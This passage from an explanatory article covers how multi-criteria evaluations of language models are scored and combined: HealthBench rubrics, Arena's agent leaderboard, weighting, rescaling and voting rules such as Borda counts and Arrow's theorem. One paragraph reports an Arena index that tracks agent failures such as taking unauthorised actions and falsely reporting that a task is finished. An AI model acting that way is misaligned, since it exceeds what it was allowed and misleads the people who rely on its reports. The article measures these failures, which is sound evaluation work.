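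points for the criteria it meets / total points for all the positive criteria

Suppose someone describes chest pain, and the rubric has these four criteria (the example is invented):

| Criterion | Points | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urges the user to call an ambulance | 10 | Yes | No |
| Lists other warning signs | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Uses plain language | 4 | No | Yes |
| Recommends a drug without asking about allergies | −8 | Yes | No |
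| **Score** | | **8 / 20 = 40%** | **10 / 20 = 50%** |

Y wins although it never mentions an ambulance. If the last criterion deducted 5 points instead of 8, X would score 55% and win. The ranking depends on a judgment about how bad the drug advice is, just as it would if physicians voted on the two answers. As with MQM, though, anyone who disagrees with the 8-point deduction can change it and recalculate.

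HealthBench assigns its criteria to five dimensions (accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness and instruction following) and can report a score for each. A dimension's influence on the total depends on the points physicians gave each criterion and, less obviously, on how many criteria they happened to write about it. Most of the criteria concern accuracy or completeness, so these two dominate the total. Completeness may get more criteria than clarity because it is easier to list facts an answer should include than ways it should be clear.

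Newer evaluations apply explicit criteria to what an assistant does as well as what it writes. In June 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard for agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks in many steps. The leaderboard uses signs such as users' disapproval and repeated attempts rather than votes alone. In October, Arena added an index that tracks failures such as taking unauthorised actions or falsely reporting that a task is finished.

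Two revisions to the agent leaderboard show that models' scores depend on how a criterion is defined. "Steerability" originally measured how often a model fixed a mistake straight after a user corrected it. Over 100 turns, a model that made ten mistakes and fixed nine would score 90%, while a model that made one mistake and failed to fix it would score 0%, despite being right more often. In September 2026, Arena began to count every turn it could judge, so models also got credit for needing no correction. In October it made a similar change to its score for using the command line, and many models' scores shifted.

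### Six methods compared

Researchers can ask about the same qualities in several ways. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues compared four scoring methods and two ways of collecting comments, spoken and written. Four models answered a question about a short text from a company intranet. From each model's 20 answers, the researchers picked one of the best and one of the worst. They assigned five participants to each scoring method and asked about honesty, comprehensibility and eight narrower criteria, such as correctness and fluency.

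| Method | Order of the models overall | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Rating each answer from 1 to 5 | GPT-4, Llama 2, Luminous, Mistral | 26 minutes |
| Saying whether each answer meets a criterion | GPT-4, Llama 2, Luminous, Mistral | 33 minutes |
| Picking the best and worst of four answers | GPT-4, Llama 2, Luminous, Mistral | 38 minutes |
| Comparing every pair of answers | GPT-4, Luminous, Llama 2, Mistral | 61 minutes |

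Popp and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was stable at the top while the other models' ranks varied considerably. But in the overall scores, Mistral was also last every time, and only the middle two models swapped places. The researchers chose models of very different quality, which makes it easy to agree on the best and worst, and they acknowledge that five raters per method are too few to compare the models reliably. The study is weak evidence either way on whether the method affects the rankings.

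GPT-4's first place also depended on averaging its two answers. Under every method, at least one other model's best answer beat GPT-4's best, but GPT-4's worst answer was much better than the others' worst. Someone who reads only the first answer therefore has reason to prefer GPT-4, while someone who generates twenty and keeps the best might prefer Luminous or Llama 2.

The two methods differed far more in cost than in their rankings. The researchers estimated that a study large enough to compare the four models reliably would cost €169 with ratings and €3,673 with pairwise comparisons. These estimates are rough because they are based on five people per method. Pairwise comparison was also slow, partly because participants judged every pair on all the criteria. Eight answers make 28 pairs, so ten criteria would require 280 judgments, while asking only which answer was better would require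 28.

### The case for overall judgments

That difference in effort is the most practical argument for an overall question, which people understand without definitions. Popp and colleagues' participants complained that criteria such as readability and fluency overlapped, and 45% had trouble deciding whether an answer was honest, partly because they associated honesty with the writer's intentions.

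An overall judgment can also reflect qualities that nobody thought to list. Some of Popp and colleagues' participants added their own criteria in written comments, although they had already been given ten. A fixed rubric that rewarded politeness would penalise the insults that some Arena users had asked for, whereas those users can vote for the response that insults them as requested. This advantage is greatest when the voter also made the request, as on Arena, because the voter knows what the answer was for.

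But voters can only weigh what they notice. Someone who asks about a drug and gets a confident, well-organised answer may not know that the dose is wrong, and Hosking and colleagues' experiment with assertive answers suggests that many won't suspect it. A regression on the votes can't recover a weight for errors that voters didn't see. For questions like this, a criterion written by a physician who knows the right dose is more useful than any number of votes. Votes are probably more useful than an expert's criterion for judging a joke or a letter to a friend.

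## What averaging across dimensions assumes, and when it misleads

Researchers who want a single ranking from several dimensions usually average the scores, weighting each dimension equally. The table gives invented mean ratings, from 1 to 5, for three summarisers. Assume that enough people rated enough summaries to rule out chance as the cause of any gap.

| System | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Mean |
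|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 4.35 |
| B | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.20 |
| C | 3.6 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 4.275 |

A has the highest average, although its summaries are by far the least faithful to their sources. To conclude that A is the best summariser, one has to assume that the points on the scale are equally spaced and worth the same on every dimension, and that good writing makes up for false statements. One also has to assume that the four dimensions deserve equal weight, don't overlap, and cover everything important.

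### What a point is worth

A's place in the table could depend on how the researchers numbered the scale. Its 3.4 for consistency might come from summaries that all scored 3 or 4, or from a set in which 60% scored 5 and 40% scored 1. In the second case, suppose the researchers had numbered the lowest point 0 instead of 1, to penalize summaries that get the whole story wrong more heavily. A's consistency would fall to 3.0 and its overall mean to 4.25. C would then come first, as long as it had no ratings at the lowest point.

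Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, show that averages can mislead even when the steps between ratings are equal, because raters must round to fit a five-point scale. For example, a rater might privately value texts from 0 to 5 and round up to the next whole number. Every text from system X is worth 3.9 to this rater and gets a 4. Half of system Y's texts are worth 3.1 and half are worth 4.1, so they get 4s and 5s. Y's ratings average 4.5 and X's average 4, even though Y's texts are worth 3.6 on average to the rater and X's are worth 3.9.

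A reversal like this can happen only when the true averages are less than a point apart. Gaps that small are common, since most new systems are slight improvements on old ones. But the example is extreme, because all of Y's texts have true scores just above a whole number. When texts vary more in quality, much of the rounding error cancels out. A slider from 0 to 100 nearly removes the problem.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also had ninety crowd workers read stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, rate each story on a five-point scale, and estimate the chance that one system was a better writer than another. The researchers expected each model to beat the next smallest, people to beat the smallest model, and people to tie with the largest. The estimated chances matched all five expectations, while the average ratings matched only two.

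The experiment suggests that average ratings are insensitive, but it gives little evidence that they reverse people's preferences. The average ratings put the four models in the expected order, though two of the three gaps between neighbours were too small to be statistically significant. They contradicted expectations only by placing the largest model above the human writers instead of level with them, and this difference was significant only at the lenient 10% level. The expected tie is also doubtful, because it comes from a study in which people couldn't tell which texts a machine had written, and they might still have liked one kind better.

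Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, also found a loss of sensitivity. They simulated evaluations and compared a statistical model that uses only the order of the ratings with one that assumes equal steps between them. The order-based model detected real differences about as often with 50 items as the equal-step model did with 100. The order-based model had an advantage because they generated the data with a model of the same kind, though they had first fitted that generating model to real ratings.

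The assumption of equal steps is especially doubtful near the top of a scale. In *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), users gave the top score of 5 to 44% of 3,608 chatbot conversations. An expert who read 50 of these gave 27 of them a 4 or less. Since all 50 had the top score, the expert could only agree or go lower, which probably exaggerates the disagreement. Still, a 5 seems to have meant anything from "no complaints" to "excellent". The fluency scores in the three-system table are all near the top of the scale.

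Even if the steps on each dimension were equal, a point of fluency wouldn't necessarily be worth the same as a point of consistency. The wording of the scale partly determines how much each dimension weighs in the average. *When Gradients Collide* (2026) gives instructions for a model judge under which one major inconsistency reduces a summary's consistency score to 1, while a summary with minor informalities can still get a 5 for fluency. A single serious factual mistake can therefore lower the consistency score from 5 to 1, which lowers the average of four dimensions by a full point. If milder instructions deducted only one point for the same mistake, the average would fall by a quarter of a point.

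In the three-system table, C leads A by 1.5 points on consistency, and A leads C by a total of 1.8 points on the other three dimensions. A stays ahead only if a point of consistency is worth less than 1.8 / 1.5 = 1.2 points on the other dimensions. Someone who thinks it is worth 1.5 points should choose C.

The trade-off that an average assumes between scores is even harder to defend when the average combines human ratings with automatic metrics. Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* that differences between automatic scores usually have a numerical meaning, whereas human ratings generally give only an order. They found that the share of text-generation papers using both rose from 39.5% in 2022 to 45.2% in 2024.

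### When strengths offset weaknesses

In an average, a high score on one dimension offsets a low score on another, which is called compensation. Li and Chaturvedi (2026) note in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* that a fluent summary with factual errors can get the same overall score as an accurate one with language errors, although the two need different fixes.

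Whether a high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on another depends on how the text will be used. Suppose an editor corrects every summary before anyone reads it. If A's summaries take six minutes to check and two to reorganise, while C's take one and nine, the total is eight minutes for A and ten for C. A's good organisation therefore makes up for its mistakes. But if a doctor reads the summaries unedited, good organisation doesn't make up for a wrong dose.

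Averaging also lets good texts compensate for bad ones, so a few terrible summaries barely lower a system's score. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that votes have the same weakness. People may prefer a system's output in more than half of all comparisons and still not want the system, because it sometimes fails catastrophically. A company might reject a chatbot that wrote even a few offensive messages.

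There is a less obvious problem with B, the only one of the three systems that scores at least 4 on everything. No set of weights can make B the sole winner. To see why, imagine using A for 40% of articles and C for the other 60%. The average scores would be:

| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% A, 60% C | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.84 | 4.08 |
| B | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.0 |

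The mixture scores at least as high as B on every dimension, so it also scores at least as high on any weighted average. Its weighted average lies between A's and C's, so A or C must also score at least as high as B. At best, B ties with A and C at 4.12, when coherence gets 60% of the weight, consistency gets 40% and the other dimensions get none.

For a reader, though, the mixture is worse than B because it would still use A, with its poor consistency, for two articles in five. Someone who mainly wants to avoid a serious weakness has good reason to choose B, but would need a rule other than a weighted average to do so.

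### Where the weights come from

Economists and statisticians have faced the same difficulties with composite indicators, which combine several statistics into one score for something like a country's competitiveness. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) warns that equal weighting doesn't mean "no weights" and may hide a lack of evidence for any particular choice of weights. It describes all weights as "essentially value judgements". Ethayarajh and Jurafsky similarly object that an unweighted average assumes every dimension is equally important.

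In the three-system table, this presumption decides the winner. Let w be the weight on consistency, and let the other three dimensions share the rest equally. A averages 14.0 / 3 on those three and C averages 12.2 / 3, a difference of 0.6. A's overall lead is therefore

0.6 × (1 − w) − 1.5 × w = 0.6 − 2.1w

This is zero when w = 2/7, or about 28.6%. Equal weighting gives consistency 25%, so an increase of less than four percentage points is enough to put C first.

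| Weight on consistency | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.54 | 4.18 | 4.15 |
| 25% | 4.35 | 4.20 | 4.28 |
| 30% | 4.29 | 4.21 | 4.32 |
| 40% | 4.16 | 4.22 | 4.40 |
| 50% | 4.03 | 4.23 | 4.48 |

Many people could say whether consistency deserves 10% or 50% of the weight, but few could choose between 25% and 30%. The OECD handbook recommends recalculating a composite with different plausible weights and reporting how the ranking changes. For these three systems, a researcher could report that A wins when consistency gets less than 28.6% of the weight and C wins when it gets more.

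Weights sometimes come from considerations that have nothing to do with quality, as Graham and colleagues found when they examined WMT's 2016 contest for systems that predict the quality of translated documents. The organisers needed a true score for each document to compare the predictions with. A professional corrected each document sentence by sentence, then went through it again as a whole to catch errors that show up only in context. The organisers combined the amounts of editing in the two rounds:

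score = 1 × first-round editing + 13 × second-round editing

The organisers chose 13 using a tuning rule. They started with a weight of 1 and raised it in steps of 1 until either the predictions of the contest's baseline system became varied enough, or the baseline's error differed by a set amount from that of a dummy system that always predicted the average. The rule was meant to produce a useful contest, and it didn't test whether an error that shows up only in context is 13 times as bad as any other error.

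Graham and colleagues then changed the weight and recalculated how well each system's predictions matched the true scores. The correlations varied "dramatically". However, because they didn't have the professional's corrected texts, they partly simulated the amounts of editing, making the totals equal the official scores at a weight of 13. The results for other weights therefore show only what could have happened.

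They also replaced the official scores with crowd workers' direct assessments of the same documents. The system that had matched the official scores best fell to third of five, and the one that had matched them worst rose to second. None of the differences between competing systems was statistically significant, and there were only 62 documents, so the new order could be due to chance. The case is stronger evidence that a weight in an official score can be chosen casually than that this one did much harm.

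### Spread and correlation

As with MQM's accuracy and fluency penalties, equal weights don't give dimensions equal influence on the ranking. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, give the example of a university dean who wants publications, teaching and administrative work to count equally, and so averages each lecturer's scores for the three. They measure a component's influence by its squared correlation with the average, which is the share of the variation in the average that the component alone predicts.

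Suppose the scores for publications, teaching and administration are unrelated, and publications have a variance of 7 while the other two have a variance of 1 each. Publications then account for 7/9 of the variance in the average, and teaching and administration for 1/9 each. (Paruolo and colleagues print 1/63 for each of these two, but the shares of unrelated components have to add up to 1.) A lecturer who wants to rise in the ranking would therefore do better to write papers than to improve their teaching.

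The dean could standardise the scores so that they all have the same variance, but correlations between them could still make their influence unequal. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, each has an influence of 0.66, compared with 0.23 for publications. Lecturers who are good at one tend to be good at the other, so the two scores move the average in the same direction. When Paruolo and colleagues examined six real indicators, including two university rankings, the nominal weights hardly ever matched the components' actual influence. In most cases, no set of weights would have given the components the influence that the designers had announced.

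Correlation has a similar effect in the three-system table. Scores vary most on consistency, by 1.5 points, and least on fluency, by 0.4. Yet the overall mean ranks the systems in the same order as fluency does (A, C, B), with the least consistent system first. A leads on coherence, fluency and relevance, and these leads together outweigh its deficit on consistency.

A common response to unequal spreads is to rescale each dimension to its observed range, so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets 0:

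rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

| System | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.44 |

The 0.4-point gap between the best and worst systems on fluency now counts as much as the 1.5-point gap on consistency. This is equivalent to giving the original fluency ratings about 45% of the weight and the consistency ratings about 12%. All three systems write well, and few readers would notice the difference between 4.5 and 4.9 in fluency, but that difference now affects the choice between A and B more than the difference on any other dimension.

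The OECD handbook warns that rescaling to the range can inflate narrow differences more than standardising does. In this example, the choice of method makes little difference, because a point of fluency counts 3.75 times as much as a point of consistency after rescaling and 3.6 times as much after standardising.

Rescaling also makes the ranking depend on which other systems are in the comparison. For example, a system D that copies random sentences from the article might score 1.6, 4.9, 4.8 and 1.5, in the order of the table. Its mean is only 3.2, too low for it to be a serious candidate. But including D widens the ranges for coherence and relevance to 3 points each, which shrinks A's rescaled leads on those dimensions. C's rescaled mean rises to 0.80 while A's stays at 0.75, so C now ranks first even though the raters' scores for A and C are the same as before.

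Plain averages of the original ratings don't have this problem, since adding D doesn't change the other means. When every dimension uses the same 1 to 5 scale, there is a good case for averaging the ratings as they are. A narrow spread on one dimension may mean that the systems hardly differ on it, in which case that dimension shouldn't affect the choice much.

### Counting one quality twice

Suppose the researchers add a fifth question, about "faithfulness", and raters take it to mean the same thing as consistency. Each system's consistency score then counts twice, and the means become 4.16 for A, 4.22 for B and 4.40 for C, so A falls from first place to last. The new question adds no information about the summaries, but it raises the weight on consistency from 25% to 40%.

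Splitting a dimension also changes the weights. If the researchers replace relevance with completeness and conciseness, and both get roughly the scores that relevance had, content selection counts for two fifths of the average and consistency for one fifth. A simple average of the six scores that NIST published in 2005 would have given five sixths of the weight to language, because five questions were about language and one was about content.

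Partial overlap between dimensions is harder to spot. Under the instructions in *When Gradients Collide*, a summary loses points for relevance if it adds unsupported claims and for consistency if it contradicts the source. If a summary says the council approved a bridge that the council rejected, that one mistake lowers two of the four scores, whereas bad organisation may lower only the coherence score.

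Researchers can't identify double counting from high correlations alone. The OECD handbook describes an index of how ready countries are for online business. The share of firms that used the internet and the share that had a website correlated at 0.88 in 2003, but one could still argue that they measured different things and that both deserved full weight. A better test is whether a single fault would have to lower both scores. A false date lowers both consistency and faithfulness because the two words mean the same thing. Systems that write fluently may also organise their summaries well, but an editor could fix the organisation without changing the fluency.

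A halo effect can cause double counting even when the definitions don't overlap. If a judge's consistency score partly reflects fluency, then averaging it with a fluency score counts fluency more than once. Li and Chaturvedi measured a similar effect in model judges. They used human ratings to divide summaries into those whose consistency was similar to their other qualities and those whose consistency was very different. A judge that assessed consistency alone should do about equally well on both groups. For three general-purpose models, the correlation with human consistency scores differed between the groups by 0.12 to 0.22. When the same models checked each claim in a summary against the source, the difference was only 0.05 or 0.06, which could be chance.

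### What the list leaves out

Leaving a dimension out of the average gives it a weight of zero. Without relevance, C would beat A in the three-system table by 4.43 to 4.30, and without coherence it would win by 4.50 to 4.27. Adding a dimension can also change the winner. A's four scores add up to only 0.3 more than C's, so adding conciseness would put C first if C led A on it by more than 0.3 points.

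Researchers sometimes leave a dimension out because of how it would affect the result. *Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing* (2026) describes a method for measuring how original an essay is, with a quality score to stop illogical essays from doing well. The quality score weights coherence and logical validity equally. It excludes fluency because text by language models is generally very fluent, so including fluency would favour AI-written essays.

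This is reasonable for a test of original thinking, where polished prose doesn't matter. The same reasoning would be odd in an evaluation for readers, because if one source of text is more fluent and readers care about that, it should score higher. Whether to include fluency and how to weight the dimensions both depend on what the score is for.

### The case for simple averages

The best defence of equal weights comes from research on prediction. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reviewed studies that used several measurements to predict an outcome, such as a student's later grades. Some predictions came from human judges and others from weighted sums. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes in three of the studies:

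| Outcome | Human judges | Random positive weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric diagnosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of graduate students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by professors | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights gave more accurate predictions than the human judges in all three cases. They also did better than fitted weights in two of them, because fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the data used to fit them. According to Dawes, fitted weights need at least 15 or 20 cases per measurement to do better than equal ones. The psychiatric study had 861 patients, and its fitted weights were much more accurate than equal weights. With four dimensions, a researcher would need at least 60 to 80 texts that also have an independent measure of quality, such as editing time.

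Dawes attributes the good results to a "flat maximum", where weights close to the best ones give almost the same predictions. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, shows why. With a single standardised measurement, the loss in explained variance is the square of the error in the weight. If the correct weight is 0.9 and a researcher uses 0.8, the loss is 0.1² = 0.01, or one percentage point. Wainer extends the argument to several measurements and concludes that equal weights usually explain only slightly less variance than the correct ones, even when the researcher knows the correct ones.

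Both defences require researchers to score every measurement so that higher is better, and to standardise the measurements before averaging them. Wainer also wants the measurements to correlate positively. Dawes calls it nonsensical to skip standardising when the measurements use different units. When ratings already share a scale, however, standardising can make a trivial difference count as an important one, as seen with fluency.

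Correlation matters because it determines how much a change of weights can change the ranking. Take two standardised scores X and Y with a correlation of r. One researcher gives Y double weight and uses X + 2Y, and another gives X double weight and uses 2X + Y. The correlation between their totals is (4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r):

| Correlation between X and Y | Correlation between the two totals |
|---|---|
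| 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 0 |

Suppose two researchers average the same two standardized scores, but one gives the first score twice the weight of the second and the other does the reverse. If the scores correlate at 0.9, the researchers will rank a large set of systems almost identically, so there is no point in arguing about the weights. It also matters little whether the scores reflect one underlying quality or separate qualities that happen to occur together. If the scores correlate at −0.8, the two researchers' weighted averages are uncorrelated, and one ranking tells you essentially nothing about the other.

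Dimensions that rise together across all the systems in an evaluation, as accuracy and fluency usually do in translation, can still conflict among the best few. In the three-system table, coherence and consistency correlate at −1. A simple average may therefore be adequate for sorting thirty systems into good, middling and bad, but a poor guide to which of the top three to use.

The flat maximum also protects only against small errors in the weights. If consistency should get 30% of the weight and a researcher gives it 25%, choosing A instead of C loses 0.03 points. For a doctor who puts 70% of the weight on consistency, C scores 4.65 and A scores 3.78. That gap exists because the doctor and the researcher want different things, not because someone misestimated the right weights.

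Equal weights can still be a sensible compromise between people who disagree. Dawes describes a dispute in Denver in the 1970s over which bullets the police should use. The policymakers cared about stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders, but couldn't agree on how much each mattered. Two researchers had ballistics experts score the bullets on each dimension and then weighted the three equally. The scores for serious injury and for danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so in effect about two thirds of the weight went to a single property of the bullet. But the winning bullet was better at stopping an attacker and less likely to injure people than the one the police were using, so it would have beaten the old one under any weights. The city council adopted it.

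## Other rules for reaching one ranking

Rules other than averaging can turn several dimension scores into one ranking. Some limit how far good scores can make up for bad ones, and others ignore the size of the gaps between systems. The table repeats the scores of the three invented summarisers and adds the results of three such rules.

| System | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Mean | Geometric mean | Lowest score | Borda points |
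|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 4.35 | 4.31 | 3.4 | 6 |
| B | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.20 | 4.19 | 4.0 | 3 |
| C | 3.6 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 4.28 | 4.24 | 3.6 | 3 |

### Penalising a weak dimension

The geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them, then takes a root:

geometric mean = (coherence × consistency × fluency × relevance)^(1/4)

Uneven scores lower the geometric mean. On two dimensions, scores of 4 and 4 give 4, while 5 and 3 give √15, or about 3.87. The penalty is small when scores are far from zero, so the summarisers stay in the order A, C, B. Even with a 3.4 for consistency, A has a geometric mean only 0.04 points below its ordinary mean.

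The result depends on where the scale starts. If the researchers regard a 3 as worthless and count only the points above it, A's scores become 1.6, 0.4, 1.9 and 1.5, and the geometric means are 1.18 for B, 1.16 for A and 1.13 for C. The rule assumes that a score of zero means a complete lack of the quality, but a scale from 1 to 5 does not define where that point lies.

Percentages do have a natural zero. GenericBot, the chatbot that replied only "I don't know" or "ok", was sensible 70% of the time and specific 0%. Its average was 35%, but its geometric mean is 0, which seems fairer. However, the geometric mean rewards balance regardless of which quality is lacking. A chatbot that is 90% sensible and 50% specific gets 67%, while one with 70% for both gets 70%, although the second talks nonsense three times as often.

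A stricter rule ranks each system by its lowest score. This puts B first, even though no set of weights could make it the sole winner. High scores don't compensate for a low one, so A would still come last if its other three scores all rose to 5. The rule also assumes that a given score means the same on every dimension, so that C's 3.6 for coherence is worse than B's 4.0 for relevance.

The lowest score is sensitive to chance. Suppose a system's true score is 4.0 on all four dimensions, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest of the four measured scores will be about 3.9 on average. A system with a true score of 3.9 on one dimension and far higher scores on the rest will also get about 3.9, so ranking by the lowest score doesn't separate the two systems.

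The result also depends on whether researchers take the lowest score before or after averaging over texts. Suppose half of a system's summaries score 5 for coherence and 3 for consistency, and the other half score 3 and 5. Averaging first gives 4 on both dimensions, so the lowest score is 4. Taking each summary's lowest score first gives 3 for every summary, so the average is 3. Readers get one summary at a time, so it makes more sense to take each summary's lowest score first.

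### Requirements and priorities

A threshold rule rejects any system that scores below a set level on an important dimension, then ranks the rest by another rule. Requiring at least 4.5 for consistency leaves only C. C also wins at any other consistency threshold above 3.4 and up to 4.9, because A is excluded and C has a higher mean than B. Requiring at least 4 on every dimension would leave only B.

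The rule assumes that quality changes sharply at the threshold. It rejects a system that scores 4.49, whatever its strengths, but accepts one that scores 4.51. When a system's true score is close to the threshold, whether it passes is a matter of chance. A cautious buyer can require the whole margin of error to lie above the threshold, but this will exclude some good systems.

Lexicographic order ranks by the most important dimension and uses the next most important only to break ties. The order is C, B, A if consistency comes first and A, B, C if coherence does. This rule assumes that no gain on a less important dimension can make up for any loss on a more important one. WMT's 2016 plan to use fluency to break ties in accuracy is an example.

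Averages of many ratings rarely tie exactly, so in practice the first dimension decides nearly everything. Researchers might therefore treat small gaps as ties, but this can make the ranking contradict itself. Suppose consistency comes first, and a gap of less than 0.2 counts as a tie:

| System | Consistency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| P | 4.90 | 3.6 |
| Q | 4.75 | 3.9 |
| R | 4.60 | 4.2 |

Q ties with P on consistency and beats it on coherence, so Q ranks above P. R ranks above Q for the same reason. But P ranks above R because it leads by 0.3 on consistency, so each system loses to another and none is best. Grouping scores into fixed bands avoids this cycle. If every score from 4.5 to 5 counts as equal, all three systems tie on consistency and R wins on coherence. The drawback is that two nearly equal scores count as different when they fall on opposite sides of a band's edge.

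### Dimensions as voters

Another approach uses only the order of the systems on each dimension, treating each order as a ranked ballot. One such method is the Borda count, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who wrote about elections in 1781. With three systems, a first place earns 2 points, a second 1 and a third 0. A comes first on three dimensions and last on consistency, so it gets 6 points. B and C get 3 each.

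The Borda count treats every step in rank as equal, instead of assuming how many points of consistency a point of fluency is worth. A gets one extra point for leading C by 0.1 on fluency, and C also gets one extra point for leading B by 0.6 on consistency.

The ranking also depends on how many points each place earns. In a toy leaderboard from *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), a proposal for using voting rules in benchmarks, one of four systems comes first on two tasks and last on the other three. It wins if only first places count but comes last under the Borda count.

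Adding a poor system can also change the order of the others. Suppose the developers of C enter a second system that scores slightly lower than C on every dimension:

| System | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 9 |
| B | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 5 |
| C | 3.6 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 7 |
| Weaker copy of C | 3.5 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 3 |

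Adding the copy moves C from a tie with B into second place, even though nobody would choose the copy over C. For each copy added, C gains a point on all four dimensions while A gains a point on only three, so four such copies would put C ahead of A.

Majority comparison avoids this problem by taking the systems two at a time. One system beats another if it scores higher on more dimensions. A beats both B and C by three dimensions to one, and B and C tie at two each. The weaker copy of C can't affect any of these results. But majority comparison can fail to produce a ranking at all:

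| System | Coherence | Consistency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4.6 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Y | 4.2 | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| Z | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.6 |

Comparing systems by which one wins on more dimensions can produce a cycle. X beats Y on coherence and relevance, Y beats Z on coherence and consistency, and Z beats X on consistency and relevance, so each system loses to another on two of the three dimensions. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles among voters in 1785. Averaging the scores breaks this cycle because it takes the size of the gaps into account. Y's large lead on consistency gives it a mean of 4.3, compared with 4.2 for X and Z.

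A single person's choices can also form a cycle, as happened in some experiments where people chose between pairs of options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), the mathematician Kenneth May explained in 1954 that this happens because people prefer whichever option is better by more criteria. Raters who compare two texts might choose this way too.

### Arrow's theorem

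In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that cycles and the Borda count's sensitivity to extra systems are part of a wider problem. Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings into one overall ranking. With systems as the candidates and dimensions as the voters, it has five conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for every possible combination of rankings | Majority comparison, used only when no cycle occurs |
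| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle | Majority comparison in all cases |
| Weak Pareto | If every dimension ranks one system strictly above another, so does the overall ranking | Declaring all systems equal |
| Non-dictatorship | No dimension's strict preferences always prevail, whatever the other dimensions show | Lexicographic order |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The overall order of two systems depends only on how each dimension ranks those two | Borda count |

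If there are at least three systems and a finite number of dimensions, no rule satisfies all five conditions. Each rule in the last column breaks just one of them, so researchers who use only rankings have to decide which condition to give up.

Non-dictatorship is much easier to give up for dimensions than for people. It is unfair to a voter if their views never count, but a dimension such as fluency can't be treated unfairly. If a reader cares about consistency above all else, that reader needs a ranking in which consistency always takes priority.

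Philosophers have also questioned the unrestricted domain. Susan Hurley argued that moral criteria, unlike people, can rank the same options in only one way, so a rule for weighing them needn't work for every combination of rankings. This argument is less convincing for quality dimensions, because researchers should choose a rule before they know the raters' scores, when almost any combination is still possible.

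Arrow's theorem applies to rankings because they don't show how large the differences are. Scores can show this, but that isn't enough to avoid the theorem's impossibility result, even if every point on a dimension's scale represents the same difference in quality. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the economist Amartya Sen showed that the impossibility remains unless one can also compare the strength of different people's preferences. For texts, one would need to know how a one-point gap in fluency compares with a one-point gap in consistency. Averaging avoids the impossibility only by assuming how points on different dimensions compare, and researchers usually have trouble justifying that assumption.

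A less demanding way to avoid Arrow's result is to use grades, such as "good" and "poor", that mean the same on every dimension, even if the distance between them is unknown. Ranking systems by their lowest grade, or by their median grade if the number of dimensions is odd, then satisfies versions of all five conditions adapted to grades. The median is a bad choice for texts, however, because a summary graded "excellent" for coherence and fluency but "terrible" for consistency has a median grade of "excellent". If "good" is easier to earn on one dimension than on another, a result closely related to Arrow's applies again.

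Some combinations of rankings never produce cycles. Suppose the systems can be arranged along a single line, such as from the most cautious to the most inventive, and each dimension has a best point on that line, with systems ranked lower the further they are from it on either side. If the number of dimensions is odd, majority comparison always gives a ranking. Researchers can check for this pattern once they have the scores, but they can't count on finding it.

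### How often the rule changes the ranking

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks that combine tasks or automatic metrics. In *What are the best systems?*, Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022) sought the Kemeny consensus, the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the individual rankings. Finding it exactly can take too much computation, so they approximated it with the Borda count. They compared the Borda rankings with rankings by mean score on three language-understanding benchmarks, where each task supplied one individual ranking.

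| Benchmark | Systems | Same winner? | Rank correlation with the mean (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 105 | Yes | 0.92 |
| SuperGLUE | 24 | Yes | 0.91 |
| XTREME | 15 | Yes | 0.82 |

Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Without ties, 0.92 means that the two rules ordered 4% of pairs differently, and 0.82 means 9%. Some systems moved more than these percentages suggest. For example, the system ranked third on XTREME by its mean came sixth under the Borda count.

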